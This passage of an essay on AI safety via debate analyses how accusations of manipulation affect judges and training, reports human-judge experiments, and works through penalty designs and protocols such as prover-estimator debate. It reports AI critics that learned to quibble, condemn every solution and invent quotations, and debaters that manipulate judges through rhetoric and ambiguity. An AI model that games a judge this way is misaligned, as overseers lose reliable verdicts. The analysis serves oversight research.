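Doubt may also change the noise, meaning the random variation in rewards. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the gap, the developer needs no extra samples. But with a small number of votes, the noise can grow. Suppose the judge votes eight times, and each vote goes to the honest debater with a probability equal to the judge's confidence. The standard deviation of the vote share is 0.14 when that confidence is 82% and 0.17 when it is 68%. If this is the only noise, the developer needs about 4.6 times as many samples when the gap falls from 0.64 to 0.36.

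A model can still learn the right lesson from a weaker signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training with a judge that makes random mistakes. They define J as the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. The size of J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards determines how fast the model changes. When they added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to program, it switched from improving to getting worse at about J = 0.

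In that account, halving J at the same noise halves the speed of learning, so training takes about twice as long. The sample calculation gives a factor of four because it concerns chance differences between batches, which Rad and colleagues leave out by following the average update.

Practical losses may be smaller still. In experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's average score on programming tests peaked at 0.892 when the checker rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 5% of faulty ones. With both error rates at 30%, J fell from 0.9 to 0.4, but the peak score fell only to 0.869. At 50%, where the checker's verdicts carry no information, the peak was 0.781. These scores come mostly from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

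Equal doubt should therefore slow training more than misdirect it, as long as the judge's mistakes are random. But accusations may cause mistakes that aren't random, and a critic that learns to exploit them could push J below zero on some problems.

### How far unanswered manipulation moves judges

These drawbacks might be acceptable if accusations prevent enough manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much manipulation occurs when nobody points it out. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI debaters about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The participants had not read the story and earned a bonus for choosing the right side.

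In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments and rebuttal in a manipulative style. The rewritten speeches were long-winded, full of professional-sounding jargon, built on a logical fallacy, or anchored to the facts the debater had stated first. The manipulative debater was right in half of the rewritten debates. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never reacted to the manipulation.

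The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of people when that speaker was manipulative and by 49.7% when the second speaker was. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), or 0.37 in log-odds. Each of the four styles moved verdicts in the same direction, by between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none of these effects was significant on its own.

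Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swung at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and none away from it, so the 8.6-point effect may be larger than that of typical rhetoric. But a debater trained for thousands of rounds against human judges might do better than these prewritten styles. The average also obscures a difference by speaking order. Compared with debates without manipulation, manipulation helped only the second speaker. In the unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker, more than when that speaker was manipulative. This could be chance, since that group had just 72 people.

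The same figure suggests that human judges may not start out neutral between the two debaters. In the unmanipulated debates, 75% chose correctly when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 32% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But that debater always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. If speaking first helps, judges who stop trusting both sides may favour the first speaker even when they have no opinion about the case.

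### Suspicion where nobody planted anything

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed bias, meaning a style or way of reasoning that might sway a judge. In the manipulated debates, 55.2% said they had (164 of 297), compared with 48.6% in the unmanipulated ones (35 of 72).

Almost half of these readers suspected manipulation where the researchers had added none. Readers were only 1.14 times as likely to report bias in a manipulated debate as in an unmanipulated one, and d′ was about 0.17, which is close to no discernment. Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable, since even the unmanipulated debaters chose facts that suited their side. The question itself may also have prompted readers to remember something suspicious. But these readers were suspicious even though no debater had accused another, so many judges may already be inclined to believe a false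 accusation.

Only 88 people, or 29.6% of those who read a manipulated debate, named the manipulative side. They chose that side less often than the others did (47.7% against 63.2%). Recognising manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they named the side after giving their verdict, and people may find more fault with a side they have just rejected.

These 88 people were about as accurate as the rest, at 52.3% against 51.2%. The manipulative debater was right half of the time, so turning against it would lead to the right answer only half of the time.

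Confidence was no better a guide, since people who rated theirs at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. A judge who abstained whenever unsure would therefore have gained nothing in these debates.

### What an accusation has to achieve

An accusation that exposes manipulation should undo some of the 8.6-point shift, but it can also make the judge give less weight to honest argument. It improves verdicts only if the benefit of the first effect outweighs the harm of the second.

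The log-odds model can express this if the probability now stands for the share of judges who choose the right answer. Suppose the judges have no leaning, honest argument has a net force A towards the truth, and manipulation by the wrong side has a force m. An accusation removes a share s of the manipulation and lowers the weight of honest argument to k. It then helps if

s × m > (1 − k) × A

If m is 0.37, the shift found by Liu and colleagues, and A is 1.5, even an accusation that removes all the manipulation does harm once it reduces the weight of honest argument by more than about 24%. If A is only 0.62, the threshold rises to 59%. Accusations are therefore easiest to justify when the honest case is only slightly stronger, because there is less honest argument to lose.

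If judges have no initial leaning and doubt weakens manipulation and honest argument by the same proportion, the side that was ahead stays ahead. When manipulation is winning, an accusation can therefore change these judges' verdict only if it makes them discount the manipulation more than the honest argument.

A hypothetical case shows how quickly routine accusations can cancel out the benefit. Suppose honest argument has a force of 0.62, so 65% of judges choose correctly when nobody manipulates. Suppose also that the wrong side manipulates in 30% of debates, and that an accusation in those debates removes half of the manipulation's effect.

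| When honest debaters accuse | Loss of weight for honest argument | Right, no manipulation | Right, manipulation | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 65.0% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Only when the opponent manipulates | 10%, in those debates | 65.0% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| In every debate | 10% | 63.6% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| In every debate | 30% | 60.7% | 56.2% | 59.3% |

Accusing only manipulative opponents raises judges' accuracy by about one point. Accusing everyone cancels that gain. Each accusation is still just as effective against real manipulation and reduces the weight judges give to honest argument by only a tenth, but the benefit occurs in 30% of debates and the reduction occurs in all of them. If the reduction rises to 30%, judges do worse than they would with no accusations.

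These figures concern verdicts, but developers may care more about what the debaters learn. With no accusations, being right raises a debater's chance of winning by 30 points in this example (from 35% to 65%), and manipulation raises the wrong side's chance by about nine. In the last row of the table, being right adds 21 points and manipulation adds less than five. The verdicts in that row are less accurate, but the advantage from honesty is almost five times the advantage from manipulation, up from about three and a half times with no accusations.

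## Whether false accusations can be made costly without silencing true ones

In the last example, accusations made judges more accurate only when honest debaters saved them for opponents who really were manipulating. Debaters have no reason to show that restraint if a false accusation goes unpunished. Designers could try to give them a reason by penalising accusations that fail.

A penalty for false accusations works only if whoever rules on accusations upholds true ones more often than false ones. That is realistic when a debater is accused of trimming a quotation, but it may not be when the alleged manipulation is subtle.

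### How large the penalty should be

A short calculation, which does not come from published work, gives the right size. Suppose Bob gains G if an adjudicator upholds his accusation and loses L if the adjudicator rejects it. The adjudicator could be the judge, a panel of people or a piece of software. If the accusation succeeds with probability p, it brings Bob pG − (1 − p)L on average, so accusing pays only when

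p > L / (G + L)

With no penalty, an accusation benefits Bob on average whenever it has any chance of success. If the penalty for failure equals the gain from success, he needs more than a 50% chance, and if the penalty is three times the gain, he needs more than 75%.

Suppose the adjudicator makes mistakes at rate e, whether the accusation is true or false. A false accusation then succeeds with probability e and a true one with probability 1 − e. The threshold must lie between these two values to deter false accusations without deterring true ones.

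| Adjudicator's error rate | Penalty needed to deter false accusations | Penalty at which true ones stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05G | 19G |
| 20% | 0.25G | 4G |
| 30% | 0.43G | 2.3G |
| 45% | 0.82G | 1.2G |
| 50% | G | G |

If the adjudicator is reliable, almost any moderate penalty for rejected accusations will deter false ones without silencing true ones. An adjudicator that is wrong half the time upholds true and false accusations equally often, so any penalty that deters false accusations also deters true ones.

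Real adjudicators may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The threshold must then lie between the share of false accusations they uphold and the share of true ones. For subtle manipulation, that gap can be narrow. Liu and colleagues' readers reported bias in 55.2% of manipulated debates and 48.6% of unmanipulated ones. If adjudicators upheld accusations at those rates, the penalty would have to be between 0.95 and 1.23 times the gain. The difference could also be due to chance, in which case no penalty would deter false accusations without deterring true ones. Adjudicators might do better than these readers, though, because an accuser would tell them what to look for.

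Bob will often suspect manipulation without being sure. If he thinks his accusation is true with probability q, it succeeds with probability e + q(1 − 2e), where e is the rate of wrong rulings. With an error rate of 10% and a penalty of three times the gain, he should accuse only if he is more than 81% sure. A debater who is 70% sure therefore stays silent, even though the judge might have wanted to hear the accusation. A smaller penalty silences fewer honest debaters and can still deter accusations made without looking at the opponent's speech. If 30% of opponents manipulate, such an accusation succeeds 34% of the time, so a penalty of slightly more than half the gain is enough to deter it.

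### Debaters who are already losing

The simplest penalty for a failed accusation is losing the debate. This does little to deter debaters who expect to lose anyway. Suppose Bob has a probability w of winning if he says nothing, wins if his accusation succeeds and loses if it fails. Compared with saying nothing, he gains 1 − w if the accusation succeeds and loses w if it fails, so accusing improves his chance of winning whenever the accusation's probability of success is above a threshold of w.

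Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, noticed the same problem in the rules they were developing at OpenAI. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success. Judges were supposed to learn from which objections debaters made and which they conceded, but what they could infer from an objection depended on which debater was losing.

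To deter a debater like this, the penalty has to be worse than losing. Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% requires an extra penalty worth 0.8 of a win. If designers give that amount to the opponent, the game stays zero-sum, but the opponent can gain by provoking weak accusations, for example by making a fair quotation look trimmed. If designers deduct it without giving it to the opponent, both debaters can gain by not accusing each other, a kind of collusion that zero-sum rewards are meant to prevent.

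Barnes and colleagues also proposed a rule for the charge that an opponent has changed the meaning of an earlier statement to suit the later debate. Each debater has a partner outside the room. When Bob makes the charge against Alice, her partner reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question she did. Bob's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Alice's partner. A correct guess wins Bob the debate, because it shows that Alice's answer depended on what came later.

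They had not tested the rule. A commenter on the post pointed out that anyone with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the charge, even if a wrong guess lost the debate, because a blind guess is right half the time. In the calculation above, this means the adjudicator's error rate for false charges is one half.

### Debate with cross-examination

That charge mattered because ambiguity was one of the main tricks dishonest debaters used in the OpenAI team's debates on physics puzzles. They used a vague term and decided what it meant only after seeing which part of the argument the opponent attacked. The complaint "my opponent keeps changing what he means" is hard for a judge to check. It is easier to check with AI debaters because of what the team called cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate and quotes its answer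 to the judge.

In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, partly because two lie "between 5 and 10". There are only four, because the debater has counted 5 twice. Under cross-examination, a copy of the dishonest debater answers that "between" excludes 5. That leaves only 7, so the honest debater can show that the claim of two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater could have attacked the addition instead.

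Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turned cross-examination into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. Alice claims that a long series of steps, some of which call for human judgement, would probably lead to the answer "yes". Bob disputes this. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice reports an estimate of how likely the answer to the next step is to be "yes", given the answers so far.
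2. Each debater gets a random number from an independent copy of the other. They combine the two numbers so that neither debater controls the result, and use it to draw an answer with the probability Alice reported.
3. Bob lets the step stand or stops the debate to challenge Alice's estimate.
4. If he stops it, the verifier tests only that estimate, by sampling human judgements on that step. Alice wins if her estimate is close enough to the result, and Bob wins if it is not.
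5. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the answer to the final step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob stops the debate there. The verifier asks human raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

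Bob can challenge only once, and the whole debate depends on the result, so a false challenge ends any chance he had of winning. If he had no chance, he loses nothing by challenging at random, but he also does little harm, because the verifier finds that Alice's estimate was accurate and she wins as she would have anyway. Bob's silence is also informative, because he could have won by challenging a bad estimate. The rules let him claim only that a particular estimate is wrong, not that Alice is manipulative in general.

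If Alice's claim is right and she plays honestly, she wins at least 60% of the time, whatever Bob does. If the claim is wrong and Bob plays honestly, she wins at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate widens this gap. The number of human judgements does not grow with the number of steps, but it depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in those steps, and it can be enormous. Even if those errors shift the final answer by no more than their own size, under the published constants the verifier must collect about 20 million judgements to check one estimate to within 1/600. Those constants are meant for a proof, and anyone using the procedure in practice would have to accept a much looser test.

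A looser test gives a debater more room to introduce small biases over many steps, because no single estimate is wrong enough for Bob to win by challenging it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when verdicts are correct and individual reports are accurate, a debater has some freedom over what else the verifier learns, and that small biases can add up over many rounds.

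The procedure also needs claims that somebody can test. Slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras on the same work include a testable accusation of manipulation. One AI claims that it could reverse the one-way function Bitcoin relies on, and the other accuses it of "lying to trick Bob", the judge. They narrow the dispute until the accuser supplies a list of inputs and predicts that the first AI's algorithm will fail on at least one or take more than an hour. The first AI supplies its code, the code doesn't work, and the accuser wins.

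If Bob accuses Alice of misleading through her tone, the verifier can't check the accusation by running code. It could ask human raters whether the passage is misleading, but raters who fall for the manipulation will say it is not, and Bob will lose for making a true accusation. Averaging more answers does not help if the raters share the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors by human judges as a problem for future work.

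### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take too long for any computer. If he has to name a range that contains a factor, he can only guess.

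*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having Alice make the accusations. She breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and must say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until a human can judge the last one directly. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

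The reward includes a penalty of the right size. Suppose Bob gives a claim probability p and Alice says this is too low. In the last round, she gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. The threshold L/(G + L) is then p, so she can expect to gain by objecting only if she is more confident in the claim than Bob was. If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice objects that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

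But this also makes some true arguments hard to defend. If an argument needs all ten of its steps, Bob can give each step a 93% chance of being correct and, treating the steps as independent, give the whole argument a 48% chance. Alice can gain at most 0.07 by correcting any one of his estimates. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the parts. A conclusion based on the majority of many drug trials can be stable, but a long mathematical proof usually isn't. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

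The guarantees also assume that the debaters learn to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both estimator and prover, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. They trained the estimator directly to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. More capable models ruled on the final claims in place of the human judge.

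The incentives had almost no effect. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated without steadily shrinking. The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a published debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

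Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from training, and say it does not refute the theory. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the problem, but their experiments can't show this, because a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts has no real chance to learn that honest play wins. The debates were also shallow, and none tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Kenton and colleagues found that much more capable models responded strongly to a debate reward, although the game was simpler and the critic learned to quibble.

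### Rules for ordinary debates

Most debate experiments let debaters argue freely, and designers can choose from several simpler rules. Asking debaters to be honest is unlikely to be enough, because the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues ignored that instruction once quibbling was rewarded. A rule has to change what the debaters gain or what the judge sees.

The team whose Qwen critic learned to condemn every solution suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, which would give the critic a reason to be honest. They have not reported testing this, and they warned that fixing one failure might only reveal subtler ones. The main difficulty is deciding whether the proposer has refuted the criticism. If the same weak judge decides, it may believe the critic again, or it may penalize the critic for a true criticism because the proposer's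 answer sounds confident.

Developers could instead send a random sample of accusations to a slower but more reliable adjudicator. Suppose a false accusation always sways the judge unless somebody audits it, and audits are always right. If developers audit one accusation in 20, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter false accusations. Honest debaters would have little to fear from perfect audits, but an audit that mistook a true accusation for a false one would impose that large penalty on them.

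The Qwen team also suggested that both debaters write their final statements at the same time, though it did not report testing this either. Simultaneous statements would remove the advantage of speaking last, which the critic's back-stab relied on, but they would also let both sides make new accusations that nobody can answer. Designers could forbid new accusations in the final statement or give the accused debater the last word. The second option resembles the format in which a reply from the proposer helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but it lets the accused give a false defence unopposed.

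Another untested suggestion is a fixed limit on the number of accusations. If Bob may accuse Alice only once, making a weak accusation means giving up the chance to make a stronger one. This deters weak accusations without anyone having to judge whether they are true. The deterrent disappears near the end of the debate, however, because an unused accusation is worth nothing, so Bob will still accuse Alice in every debate. A limit covering many debates would force him to choose among opponents, but he would make the accusations most likely to change the verdict, whether or not they were true. Once he had reached the limit, later opponents could manipulate without fear of exposure.

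Limiting a critic to one objection may not reduce accuracy much, since the first critique provided most of the benefit in the debates run by Elasky and colleagues. But their critics had not trained against the judge, and the debates limited the number of messages rather than accusations. Word limits like those in Kenton and colleagues' experiments also restrict how much a critic can allege.

Designers could also require every accusation to quote the passage it concerns. This would rule out vague accusations such as "my opponent is using rhetoric" and give the judge something to check. The critic that invented quotations shows that the rule needs enforcement, and software can do this by searching the opponent's speech for the exact words. Khan and colleagues used a similar check for quotations from stories, but nobody appears to have tested it on accusations. The check would not stop a debater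 from quoting a real sentence and misdescribing it. An accusation of omission would have to quote the source the opponent left out. A debater who noticed a slant across a whole speech might have no suitable sentence to quote.

The most drastic rule is to hide general accusations from the judge, for example by having a separate model delete any accusation that points to nothing the judge could check. Such accusations carry little information when debaters face no penalty for making them, so the judge would usually lose little by not seeing them, and they could not make it more suspicious of true claims. If the judge knew about the rule, it would not take the absence of a general accusation as a sign that the opponent was honest. Debaters would also stop gaining from these accusations, so training would no longer encourage them.

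Having a model delete general accusations is also only a suggestion. Debaters might learn to disguise general accusations as specific ones, for example by attaching them to a harmless quotation, and the model could make mistakes. The rule would also silence an honest debater who knew that an argument was false but could not find the flaw. Developers could save the deleted accusations and have people investigate a sample, which would preserve some of these warnings without letting them influence the verdict.
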